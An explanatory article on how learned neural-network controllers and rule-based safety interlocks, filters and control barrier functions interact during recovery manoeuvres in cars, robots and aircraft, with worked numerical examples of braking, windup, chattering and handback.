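# Learned controllers and rule-based safety interlocks that act during recovery

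## What learned controllers and safety interlocks are, and how they meet

A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, that engineers train instead of writing as explicit rules. An interlock is a protection system with fixed, human-written logic that blocks, changes or replaces a command when a stated condition holds. Many machines have both. A neural network may move a humanoid robot's limbs while a separate program corrects any command that would drive an arm into a shelf. A car with a learned driving system may also have automatic emergency braking. An aircraft may have flight envelope protection, which keeps whoever is flying from exceeding the airframe's limits.

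Most of the time the interlock does nothing and the learned controller alone controls the machine. The interlock acts when the machine is near danger. At that point the learned controller is often taking a corrective action (also called recovery), which is a manoeuvre meant to bring the machine back from a dangerous or abnormal state. The two systems then operate the same motors or brakes within a fraction of a second of each other, and their designers may never have considered them together.

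### The control loop and the trained policy

Any controlled machine runs a loop. Its state is its full physical condition at one moment, including its position, speed and joint angles. Sensors measure part of the state to produce an observation. The controller turns the observation into a command, such as a steering angle or a torque, and an actuator (a motor, a brake, a hinged surface on a wing) turns the command into force. The force changes the state, and the loop begins again. An interlock usually sits between the controller and the actuator. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) ran an interlock 50 times a second on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot.

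Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce the controller. Engineers define a reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour, and let the network issue commands, usually in a simulator. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that commands followed by more reward become more likely. The robot controllers in the work of Mohnot and colleagues earned reward for following a reference motion closely. Engineers don't write a rule for a slipping foot. If the finished controller copes with slips, it does so because slips occurred in training and coping with them earned reward. The network has also learned what its commands do in the loop it trained in, and adding an interlock changes that loop.

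Engineers add an interlock because they often cannot prove that a learned controller is safe enough. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that neural network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees of any kind. It describes an alternative, run time assurance (RTA), in which engineers leave the controller untrusted, monitor it as it runs, and have a simpler mechanism intervene when needed to keep the system safe. Only the simpler mechanism needs extensive verification, and it works with any controller, so engineers can change the network without a new safety proof. This independence is a large practical advantage, but it also means that the interlock's logic takes no account of what the controller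 is in the middle of doing.

### Forms of protection

In the narrow sense, an interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. More broadly, the term covers several devices that handle commands in quite different ways.

The simplest safety interlock is a limit on commands, like the stop on a bath tap that keeps the water below scalding. In software, if the allowed range is −1 to 1, a limiter replaces any command above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1.

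An emergency stop, like the red button on an escalator, halts the machine. It suits machines that are safe when standing still. A car can pull up, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues give a safe loiter circle as the place for it to retreat to. A warning, like the beep of a parking sensor, leaves the command unchanged. A neural network receives a warning only if engineers add it as an input.

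The simplex architecture switches from an untrusted controller to a simpler trusted one, the backup controller, when a monitor demands it. A hospital's diesel generator does the same job when the mains fails. The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour: it has hit nothing yet, and no braking will save it. The monitor therefore needs a safe set S, which contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the machine out of harm from then on. Write x for the current state, d for the command that the learned controller proposes, b(x) for the backup's command and F(x, d) for the predicted state one step later. The command u that reaches the actuator is then

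u = d if F(x, d) lies in S, and u = b(x) otherwise.

The interlock must eventually return control to the learned controller, a step called the handback. An unlatched design hands back as soon as the triggering condition clears, which can make the machine switch back and forth between the two controllers. A latched design waits for a separate release condition. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is latched. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and fallen from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot was not attempting his own recovery when the system took over, whereas a neural network keeps issuing commands at every step.

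A safety filter checks every proposed command and changes it only as far as a safety condition requires. Lane-keeping assistance that adds just enough steering to hold a car inside the line is a familiar case. With U for the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, the standard filter computes

u = the command v in U that minimises ‖v − d‖², subject to a(x)·v + c(x) ≥ 0.

The first part keeps the result close to the proposal d. The inequality is the safety condition. Engineers often derive its coefficients a(x) and c(x) from a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe. The condition allows the CBF to decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero.

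For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 15 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by up to 8 m/s², needs about 14 metres to stop. A natural CBF is the distance to the wall minus that stopping distance, and the filter might allow this margin to shrink, per second, by at most its current value. At this speed, the filter still permits slight acceleration 30 metres from the wall, but it requires braking at nearly 5 m/s² at 20 metres and full braking at 14 metres. If the controller is already braking that hard, the filter leaves its command unchanged.

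When two systems issue commands at once, some rule, called the arbitration, must decide which command reaches the actuator. Each of the two formulas above is such a rule. Other designs give a person full or partial final authority. The computers of an Airbus A320 discard the portion of a stick command that would carry the aircraft past its limits, whereas the crew of a Boeing 777 can exceed the limits by using extra force on the controls.

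### Why interlocks engage during recovery

An interlock normally triggers at a threshold of closeness to danger, such as seconds to collision or metres of clearance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a runtime assurance (RTA) mechanism as one that responds near the boundary of the safe set and passes commands through everywhere else. Recovery takes place near the same boundary. If a controller corrects early enough to stay away from it, the interlock doesn't trigger. The interlock therefore acts only during late, hard recoveries, which have the least room for error.

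Designers have good reason to keep the strip thin, because people switch off a protection system that interrupts them needlessly. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study for that system, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers concluded that the automatic recovery should begin when less than 1.5 seconds remain before an automatic pull-up would be too late to avoid scraping the ground. Hobbs and colleagues count an activation as free of nuisance if it comes after an aware pilot would have manoeuvred. Taken literally, this criterion means that an alert pilot has always begun to recover by the time the system fires. If a competent learned controller takes the pilot's place, it too will already be recovering when the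 system fires, so the overlap follows from the specification.

Recovery may also need extreme commands. A robot that has lost its balance may have to throw out an arm or a leg, and a limit chosen for ordinary motion will clip the movement. A filter that guards clearance will brake an arm moving fast towards a shelf, and its condition may contain no term for balance. In one simulated run illustrated by Mohnot and colleagues, the filter corrected the robot's motion to keep its torso clear of an obstacle, and the robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee. While the robot was still regaining its coordination, its hand triggered another constraint, so the filter corrected the recovery motion too. This run shows that a filter can act on a recovery motion, but a single run is little evidence of how often that happens.

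### Automation surprise, with and without a pilot

Researchers who study airline pilots call one result of such meetings an automation surprise, meaning an action by an automated system that the party sharing control with it did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions that crews ask about their own cockpits, such as "What is it doing now?" They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews mostly noticed the mismatch between their expectations and the automation's behaviour only when the aircraft did something odd, which could leave little time to correct the problem.

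Applied to a neural network, the term can mean that the network's inputs have left the range they covered in training, or that its commands no longer have the effects they had there. Engineers can measure both, and neither meaning implies that the network experiences anything. Mohnot and colleagues argue that a filter added after training causes both, because it changes the commands the robot executes and therefore the states it reaches. The conditions from the cockpit apply fairly well to networks: an interlock acts without being instructed to, a network trained without it has no learned response to it, and the network often has no input indicating that the interlock is active. The network is in a worse position than a crew, however, because a crew can stop to reason or disconnect the automation, while a network with fixed weights has only the responses it learned in training.

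One remedy is to train the controller with the interlock switched on. But the controller may then become dependent on that interlock and perform safely only while it is active. Simulation experiments on controllers trained with and without protection give some evidence of how serious this risk is.

### One car, one swerve

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 60 km/h on a dry road when the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, defines time to collision as the distance along the direction of travel divided by the closing speed in that direction. Here it is 1.2 seconds. Once the stationary car appears in its observation, the controller commands a corrective action, a hard swerve to the left with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². At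 that acceleration, the car moves sideways by its own width in about 0.8 seconds.

In this example, the car's emergency braking is the interlock, and it triggers when the time to collision falls to 1.0 second (an invented threshold). This happens 0.2 seconds into the swerve, when the car has moved about 12 centimetres sideways. The swerve has not changed the time to collision, because its definition has no sideways term. The original 2020 text of the regulation requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s², and this system's demand is 8 m/s². Under the United Nations definition, a dry road has a peak braking coefficient of 0.9, which gives the tyres roughly 8.8 m/s² to share between slowing and turning. Braking at 8 m/s² leaves about 3.7 m/s² for turning, so the same steering command now produces about 60 per cent of the turn it produced before the braking began.

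The braking is reasonable because it slows the car and gives it more time, and the car may well still clear the obstacle. But a network that was trained without emergency braking now receives observations of a car that is slowing hard and turning too little, which is an automation surprise as defined above. It may respond by steering more. If it does, the wheels are turned too far when the obstacle is no longer ahead and the brakes release at the handback. The tyres then recover their full sideways grip, and the car darts across the next lane.

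Arbitration could have prevented this or made it worse. The regulation lets a driver override the braking at any time by a conscious action, and gives steering as an example. This provision was written for human drivers. If a network is driving, the car's designers must decide whether a hard steering command cancels the braking. If it does, a network that steers hard by mistake will also cancel the braking. A simplex design would have given a backup controller control of both steering and brakes. A safety filter would have tried to find the smallest change to both that met its condition.

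The swerve example and its numbers are invented. The evidence about real machines varies in strength. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but those assumptions include a model of the machine, and real machines differ from their models. In simulation, researchers can repeat a scene thousands of times and change one thing at a time, but only in a world that programmers built. Hardware tests include real friction and delay, but researchers can run fewer of them. In one study, Mohnot and colleagues scored each trained controller on 4,096 simulated episodes and had ten physical trials per condition on the robot. Accident investigations record real deaths in great detail, but in the air accidents it was a human crew that was surprised, so their lessons apply to a neural network only by analogy.

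## How an override disturbs the controller it overrides

Long before neural networks, factory controllers had valves that could open no further and operators who took over by hand, so control engineering has well-developed explanations of what an override does to the controller underneath. Most of these explanations apply to learned controllers with little change. They also show that a machine can crash even when its controller is competent and its interlock does what its designers intended.

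### Braking and steering share one supply of grip

*Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) represents the limit on a tyre's force, which braking and turning share, as a friction ellipse whose size is proportional to the weight on the tyre. As an illustration, take an idealised road on which the ellipse is a circle and the tyres supply 8 m/s² in total. Braking b and sideways acceleration s then have to satisfy

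b² + s² ≤ 8².

If a car's tires can provide at most 8 m/s² of total acceleration, a swerve at 6 m/s² leaves √(64 − 36), or about 5.3 m/s², for braking. If automatic braking uses all 8 m/s², the tires have no force left for steering, however far the front wheels turn.

The capacity left for steering falls faster as braking approaches the limit. Braking at 4 m/s² leaves 6.9 m/s² for steering, braking at 7 leaves 3.9, and braking at the limit of 8 leaves none. An interlock that always brakes as hard as it can therefore interferes with a swerve far more than one that brakes slightly below the limit.

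Suppose a car doing 20 m/s must move 2 metres sideways to miss an obstacle 20 metres ahead. The 6 m/s² swerve takes about 0.8 seconds, in which the car covers 16 metres, so it misses the obstacle. Full braking needs 25 metres to stop the car, so a car that only brakes hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. That is a good result for a car that is not swerving, because it cuts the impact speed by more than half. But if full braking starts at the same moment as the swerve, the car goes straight on and hits an obstacle that the controller alone would have avoided. With braking at 5.3 m/s² during the swerve, the car would still have missed it.

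Real tyres behave in more complicated ways. *Dodging the Moose* (2026) uses a non-linear tyre model for automated evasive manoeuvres on a real vehicle because these are expected to push the tyres past their peak force. The steering limits in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* assume that the tyres don't slip lengthwise during the manoeuvre, an assumption that emergency braking breaks. In the vehicle tests of *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), braking one front wheel harder than the other also turned the steering wheel towards the less-braked side, which counteracted the sideways movement that the brakes were producing. However, steering and one-sided braking together moved the car sideways better than either alone in the same tests, so the two actuators complement each other when one system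 plans both.

A human driver or a conventional controller loses exactly as much steering force as a neural network does.

### Arbitration between two brake commands

The table illustrates four arbitration rules on the same idealised road. The controller commands less braking than the interlock in one case and more in the other. All values are in m/s².

| Rule | Controller 4, interlock 6 | Controller 7, interlock 6 |
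|---|---|---|
| Largest wins | 6 | 7 |
| Sum, up to the tyres' limit | 8 | 8 |
| Latest wins | 4 most of the time, otherwise 6 | 7 most of the time, otherwise 6 |
| Interlock has fixed priority | 6 | 6 |

Adding the commands uses up all the grip in both cases, although neither system commanded full braking. "Latest wins", where the most recent command takes effect, is often an accident of two programs writing to the same place. The program that writes more often is then in control most of the time, whether or not its commands are right. If the controller issues a command every 20 milliseconds and the interlock every 50, the interlock's command is in force for only about a fifth of the time.

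In the right-hand column, fixed priority weakens the braking in the middle of an emergency, because the controller was already braking harder than the interlock required. *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions* gives "emergency braking always comes first" as a typical example of a fixed-priority rule. The other type of rule that the paper describes avoids this problem by letting the lowest acceleration prevail, which for brakes means "largest wins".

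No single rule for resolving conflicting commands suits every actuator. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, object that giving one system priority sacrifices the other's action. They modelled 24 functions of a car, such as cruise control, and needed only six rules, one for each quantity that the functions could change, but the appropriate rule differed between quantities. For two stability functions that steer in opposite directions, they suggest that the average might be reasonable. Averaging works for small corrections within a lane, but if one system swerves left around an obstacle and the other swerves right, it can send the car straight at the obstacle.

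A rule can also work for the brakes alone but be wrong for the car as a whole. Suppose the controller commands no braking because it is swerving at 6 m/s². The "largest wins" rule applies the interlock's 6 m/s² of braking, which leaves 5.3 m/s² for a swerve that needs 6. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, make the same point about steering angle and speed, which a car must set together to turn without skidding. Their solution decides the steering first and passes the result to the rule for speed. Information must flow only one way, because if each rule waits for the other's result, one of them has to use an old value. *Investigating and Coordinating Safety-critical Feature Interactions in Automotive Systems Using Simulation* likewise found that giving one function priority could be insufficient, but that it worked to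 coordinate the functions based on the physical quantity they both affect.

These conflicts long predate learned driving controllers. According to Bocovich and Atlee, the braking controllers of the 2010 Toyota Prius interacted in a way that reduced drivers' ability to brake, and crashes and injuries followed. Some developers avoid having to arbitrate between two systems by switching one off. Uber, for example, disabled the factory emergency braking on its test cars while its own software was driving.

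Learned controllers make good arbitration harder in one respect. In the method of Zibaeenejad and colleagues, each function outputs a goal, such as a target speed, and the arbitration resolves conflicts between goals before the goals are converted into engine or brake commands. A network that turns camera images directly into steering and brake commands outputs no such goal, so the arbitration can use only the commands.

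### Memory that goes wrong during an override

Many conventional controllers contain an integral term, which adds up the error over time and issues a command proportional to the total. This removes small persistent errors, such as the speed a car loses on a gentle slope. The term also keeps adding up the error while something else controls the actuator.

Suppose a cruise control is set to 20 m/s with an integral gain of 0.1 per second squared, and an interlock holds the car at 16 m/s for 5 seconds. The 4 m/s error integrates to 20 metres, so the integral term grows by 0.1 × 20 = 2 m/s². At the handback, the controller commands this unwanted acceleration on top of its normal response. On a level road, the integrated error returns to its old value only after the car has exceeded its set speed for long enough to make up the 20 metres.

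Windup occurs when a controller's integral term keeps growing while the actuator cannot follow its commands. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6° hill at 5 seconds, where full throttle is barely enough. The car regains its set speed at 25 seconds, but by then the integral has grown so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and does not settle until 40 seconds. The throttle's limit causes windup in their example, but an interlock cuts the connection between command and actuator in the same way. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, lists override control and recovery from a fault among the situations in which a controller's internal memory needs special handling.

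The standard cure, anti-windup, sends the applied command back to the controller. In the version that Åström and Murray describe, the integral term changes at the rate

k·e + K·(u − w),

where e is the error, u the command that the actuator applied, w the command that the controller computed, and k and K are gains. Normally u and w are equal and the second part vanishes. During an override it pulls the computed command towards the applied one. With k at 0.1 and K at 2, the value in their simulation, the gap in the cruise control illustration settles at 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.2 m/s², so the command hardly changes at the handback. A larger K closes the gap further, but then sensor noise can reset the integral by mistake.

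A handover without a jump is called bumpless transfer. The course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* describe achieving this with a "tracking" input that the controller's output follows while a person has manual control. But if an interlock has control instead and releases it while braking at 6 m/s², a controller that has tracked it will also start by braking at nearly 6 m/s², which may no longer be appropriate.

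The other common fix is to freeze the integral. In Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the integral stops accumulating when the controller's output reaches its configured maximum or minimum. But an interlock may replace a command that is well inside those limits, which does not trigger the freeze. Both fixes therefore need a connection from the interlock back to the controller, and an interlock that engineers add later as an independent unit often has none. Research on the two problems has begun to overlap. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (2025) derives an anti-windup scheme from CBFs, the functions that many safety filters use, and tests it in simulation.

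Few neural network controllers have an integral term, but many receive a record of their own recent commands, and an override disrupts this record in a similar way. Åström and Murray describe an equivalent problem in conventional controllers that use an observer, a running model that estimates the machine's state from its commands and measurements. If the actuator saturates and the observer still receives the command that the controller computed, it bases its estimate on a command that the actuator did not apply. They solve this by giving the observer the applied command instead.

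Mohnot and colleagues do the same for their humanoid's network. A network can infer how the body is responding by comparing the robot's recent movements with recent commands. A safety filter corrupts that inference if the record of commands contains the network's original proposals instead of what the filter changed them to. The researchers therefore give the network the previous command after filtering, together with the filter's corrections over the preceding ten steps. In their simulations, adding the history of corrections reduced the time the robot spent violating a constraint.

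Suppose a driving network has trained on roads of varying grip and has learned to double its steering when the car turns half as much as commanded. If an interlock's braking halves the turn, the network's record of recent steps matches the one a slippery road would produce, so the network doubles its steering. The grip returns as soon as the interlock hands back control, but the misleading steps remain in the record. If the record holds ten steps and the network runs at 50 steps a second, they take 0.2 seconds to clear.

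A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, has no such fixed limit. Windup is a solved problem for conventional controllers, provided that they receive a signal about the override, but it is considerably worse for recurrent networks. Engineers can reset an integral because they know which number it is and what it means. A recurrent memory may consist of hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning, and resetting them all would also erase the network's estimate of the load or the road surface. Mohnot and colleagues used networks without recurrent memory, so their results do not show whether the remedy works for recurrent ones.

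### Repeated switching at a threshold

Suppose a controller drives a robot towards a wall at 0.2 m/s, and an interlock backs it away at the same speed whenever it is less than 1 metre from the wall. The interlock checks the distance ten times a second. The robot moves 2 centimetres between checks, enough to cross the threshold each time, so control switches between the controller and the interlock at every check and the robot shakes back and forth five times a second. Engineers call this chattering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board components and make the interventions feel abrupt to passengers.

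Hysteresis slows the switching down by using different thresholds for engaging and releasing. If the interlock engages at 1 metre and releases at 1.1, each cycle takes a little over a second, but the interlock may be in control anywhere in the 10 centimetres between the thresholds. A minimum dwell time keeps the interlock in control for a set period. With a dwell time of 2 seconds, the cycle lasts about 4 seconds, but the robot keeps backing away for the full 2 seconds even if somebody has stepped behind it. Only the interlock can have a dwell time, because a controller with guaranteed time in control could drive into the wall. Neither method removes the cause, which is that the controller heads for the wall every time it regains control.

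Chattering can also invalidate the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) explain in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that a filter's guarantee depends on a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error. Engineers usually measure that error under ordinary commands. Rapid reversals near the boundary may produce errors larger than the bound, and the machine can then cross the boundary even though the filter has worked as designed.

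Researchers disagree somewhat about which designs chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching to a backup controller, and write that a filter that computes the smallest safe change eliminates it because the filter's output varies smoothly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report chattering from filters of that kind too, and Mohnot and colleagues saw violent oscillation when a CBF filter blocked their robot's reach. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters, including those that adjust the command by optimisation, intervene in an all-or-nothing way. Both sides can be right, because a smooth filter doesn't guarantee that the whole control loop behaves smoothly. A filter that runs in discrete steps on an imperfect model may correct slightly late, and therefore more strongly, and push the machine back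 far enough for the controller to start forward again. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out that even a controller that is stable on its own can end up in an endless cycle or stuck at the wrong resting point once a filter is active.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce chattering with a filter that simulates the controller over the next several steps and minimises corrections across all of them. A standard filter minimises only its next correction, so it may let the machine come very close to the boundary and then correct hard. On a small Crazyflie drone, looking ten steps ahead cut the average oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6. The safety condition stays the same, so a poor prediction of the controller's behaviour affects how smoothly the machine moves but not the safety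 guarantee. The drawback is that the filter intervenes earlier, which may annoy a human operator or interrupt a recovery that would have succeeded. They reject the simpler option, penalising all rapid changes of command, because it would also slow down safe rapid commands.

Conventional controllers also chatter, but training can make chattering worse in a network. Mohnot and colleagues observe that when the filter blocks a movement, a slight push against the limit and a hard one can produce the same executed command. If the reward depends only on what the robot then does, both pushes earn the same reward, so training does not favor the slight one. The reward needs an explicit penalty for the corrections the network causes.

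### Delay and different pictures of the world

An interlock that receives late information may interrupt a recovery that is already succeeding. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 16 metres from an obstacle, and its controller is braking at 8 m/s². The car needs 14.1 metres to stop, so it will stop with nearly 2 metres to spare. The interlock has a current distance reading, but its speed estimate is 0.2 seconds old. Because the car has been braking, that estimate is 16.6 m/s, which implies a stopping distance of 17.2 metres, so the interlock takes over. The error grows with how hard the controller brakes, so this fault appears mainly during recoveries. If the distance reading were equally old, the two errors would nearly cancel out.

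Delay after the decision also causes trouble, because a filter may approve a command that is safe in the present state but that the actuator carries out a moment later in a different one. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) treats this delay as a design problem in its own right. Learned controllers add to it when they issue commands in chunks of several steps. After an override, the remaining commands in the chunk were planned for a path the machine is no longer on. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a remedy that gives every chunk an expiry time. Once that time passes, the machine withholds the chunk unless a new check approves it, and a fallback covers the interruption.

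The two systems may also have different sensors. On the physical robot of Mohnot and colleagues, motion-capture cameras gave the filter the positions of the robot's pelvis and the obstacle, a ball, while ordinary tracking networks received no information about obstacles. The paper illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment in which the ball is slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the hand's path. The network receives the same inputs in both cases and so issues the same commands, although the hand should move in opposite directions. Even a perfect memory of past corrections doesn't help until the filter has made its first correction.

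Giving both systems the same sensors removes the disagreement between them, but a single fault can then give both wrong data. Hobbs and colleagues give an example from the F-16's ground collision system, where a failed navigation unit must not be able to make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The requirements therefore forbid the automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, and engineers can add checks that each component is still sending signals and that its values are plausible. *Physical AI* gives the same warning about shared processors, memory and power supplies, whose failure can disable a learned policy and its safeguard together. Designers have to choose between the risks of disagreement and shared faults whether or not the controller is learned. A conventional controller at least has a written list of the quantities it uses, whereas a network trained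 on images may depend on features that nobody has identified.

### Handback in an unfamiliar state

When the interlock releases control, it leaves the machine in a state that the controller's commands didn't produce. The command may also jump, though filters can smooth the jump. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a filter that starts each calculation from the command the machine last executed. Once the filter has nothing left to correct, the gap between the applied command and the controller's command shrinks exponentially. This is closely related to bumpless transfer. For example, at a rate of 2 per second, a gap of 4 m/s² falls to about 0.5 m/s² after one second. During that second, the controller doesn't have full control, which could matter if it has to swerve again.

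Even when the command is smooth, an override can leave the controller in a state unlike any in its training data. Suppose a driving network has trained on parking at 5 m/s and on swerves at 20 m/s in which the car pointed 15 degrees away from its lane. An interlock brakes during a swerve and returns control with the car moving at 5 m/s and pointing 15 degrees off. The training data included that speed and that angle, but may never have combined them, so the network's output could be almost anything.

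Release conditions rarely check for this. The F-16's condition concerns only the ground and leaves the rest to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues also mention releasing control after the backup has run for a fixed time, once the machine has reached a particular configuration, or after a human operator has assessed the problem. Requiring a particular configuration is the most useful of these for a network, because engineers can choose one that occurred often in training. But the interlock must then steer the machine there, which takes longer and requires a more capable backup.

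An override may also interrupt a controller halfway through a plan. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) examined a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. The policy had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, but the filter checked each command against a safety condition that covered only the next step. When the filter intervened more aggressively, the rate of near mid-air collisions rose towards the baseline level, which the paper attributes to disruption of the learned sequences. Giving the policy worst-case estimates of the other drones' positions, without altering its commands, worked better. The result may not generalise to better filters, because the safety condition was designed by hand, the policy had trained without it, and the drones could choose only from a fixed set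 of commands, which made every correction coarse.

Conventional controllers can also fail when they resume far from the conditions they were designed for. A linear autopilot tuned for level flight, for example, may do badly in a steep dive. But engineers can often calculate the region from which a simple controller will recover, and keep the interlock in control until the machine is inside it. For a large network they usually have to estimate that region by testing, so using a learned controller worsens this problem more than the others described here.

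Calculations like these show that a failure is possible and what conditions it requires. In the example with the obstacle and the swerve, automatic braking turns a miss into a crash only if the obstacle is between about 16 and 25 metres away when both systems act. If the obstacle is closer, the swerve fails too, and if it is further away, the brakes alone stop the car. At 20 m/s, the car crosses this range in less than half a second. How often real cars begin a swerve within it depends on traffic, sensors and the particular network, so that frequency cannot be calculated from the friction limit.

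## What the mathematics of safety filters guarantees and what it leaves open

Engineers can prove that a machine with a safety filter will stay in the safe set if it starts there, which they usually cannot prove for the network alone. The proof depends on a model of the machine and several other assumptions, and it covers only what the designers wrote into the safe set. A filtered machine may still stop short of its goal, and a quantity the safe set leaves out may grow without limit.

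### The condition and the guarantee

The theory applies to machines that engineers can model in the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the change that happens by itself (a car rolling on, a pole falling over) and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. With the CBF h(x) as the safety margin, the CBF condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α·h(x) ≥ 0.

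The first term is the margin's rate of change, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. With α at 5 per second, a 1-metre margin may shrink at up to 5 m/s, and a 10-centimetre margin at up to 0.5 m/s. A larger α makes the filter less restrictive, but the filter then intervenes later, when less margin remains.

If a(x) collects the terms that multiply u, and c(x) the rest, this is the inequality a·u + c ≥ 0 of the standard filter, which picks the permitted command nearest to the controller's proposal d. With a single condition and no limits on the command, the solution is a short formula. If a·d + c is not negative, the filter leaves d unchanged. Otherwise it computes

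u = d − (a·d + c)·a / ‖a‖²,

which pushes the command in the direction that raises the margin, and only as far as necessary.

Because the margin never shrinks faster than α·h per second, its value after t seconds is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is positive however long the machine runs. This argument does not depend on the controller, so the guarantee holds for an untrained network as well as for a good one.

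The guarantee depends on the filter's model of the system. For example, a filter may calculate a car's safety margin from a wall by assuming that the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the road allows only 6 m/s², a car still moving at 15 m/s when its margin reaches zero will hit the wall at 7.5 m/s, even though the filter brakes as hard as it can.

The actuators must also be strong enough to satisfy the condition everywhere in the safe set. The car's margin therefore includes its stopping distance. Distance alone would be a poor margin because it changes at the car's speed, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. Much of the theory puts no limit on the size of a command, so designers must check separately that the real actuators can deliver what the filter computes.

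Time is continuous in the proof, but a real filter computes a command and holds it until the next step. Suppose a robot that can change its speed instantly is 1 metre from a wall, and α is 5. The filter lets it approach at up to 5 m/s. If the filter recalculates every 0.02 seconds, the step Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, the robot travels 10 centimetres at that speed before the next calculation. If it recalculates every 0.3 seconds, the robot would travel 1.5 metres, so it hits the wall. In this simple case, the guarantee holds only if α times the time step is at most 1.

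Finally, the optimisation needs a solution at every state. Chen and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that some command satisfies the condition with room to spare, which also prevents the filter's output from jumping. Several obstacles together can make this impossible. For example, a robot between a wall and an approaching forklift may have no command that satisfies the conditions for both. Engineers can check some of these assumptions by calculation, but a proof cannot show how often they hold for a real machine on a wet road.

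### A robot that stays safe and never arrives

Suppose a robot moves at exactly the velocity it is commanded, and the command is minus its position, so its goal is the origin. Starting from (6 m, 0 m), it heads for the goal at 6 m/s and slows as it gets closer. A round obstacle of radius 1 m, centred at (3 m, 0 m), blocks its path. The filter's margin is the distance to the obstacle's edge, and α is 5.

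The filter does nothing until the robot reaches (5, 0), where the margin is 1 metre and the robot's speed is exactly the permitted 5 m/s. The margin then shrinks exponentially, and one second later the robot is 7 millimetres from the obstacle and almost at rest. It is settling at (4, 0), where the controller commands 4 m/s towards the goal and the filter adds 4 m/s in the opposite direction. The filter's guarantee holds, but the robot will never reach the goal.

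The robot halts only if it is exactly on the line. Suppose it is touching the obstacle slightly to one side, at an angle θ around the edge from (4, 0). The filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle and leaves the part that points along the edge, which moves the robot away from the halting point at 3 sin θ metres per second. A small offset grows about twentyfold every second. Starting from 1 millimetre, the robot is a quarter of the way around the obstacle after about 2.5 seconds, and at about 110 degrees the way to the goal is clear. The stop is therefore unstable here, and a little sensor noise would end it. However, a delay of a few seconds can matter a great deal during a recovery.

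### Which obstacles trap the robot

The robot can halt only where its command points straight into the obstacle. With this controller, that means a point where the line to the goal meets the edge at a right angle. When the robot is pressed against the edge, it slides in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal, so a halting point is a trap if it is closer to the goal than the points of the edge on either side of it. Write ℓ for the distance from the halting point to the goal and R for the obstacle's radius of curvature at that point. A small sideways offset then grows, per second, at the rate

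ℓ/R − 1,

and a negative value means that it shrinks.

For the round obstacle the rate is 4/1 − 1 = 3. No round obstacle can trap this robot, because the halting point is on the side away from the goal, so ℓ is always greater than R. A flat wall has an infinite R and a rate of −1, so the robot settles in front of it. A dent facing the robot has a negative R and holds the robot even more firmly. An obstacle that bulges towards the robot can also trap it if the obstacle is broad enough. An ellipse with the same centre, 2 metres thick and 6 metres across, has an R of 9 at (4, 0), which gives a rate of about −0.56. It traps any robot pressed against its face within about 2.8 metres of the middle.

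Whether the robot gets trapped depends as much on the controller as on the obstacle's shape. If the command is (−x, −5y), the controller corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as errors in x, as one trained to follow a line might do. At the original round obstacle, the rate is then 4 − 5 = −1, and the robot is trapped.

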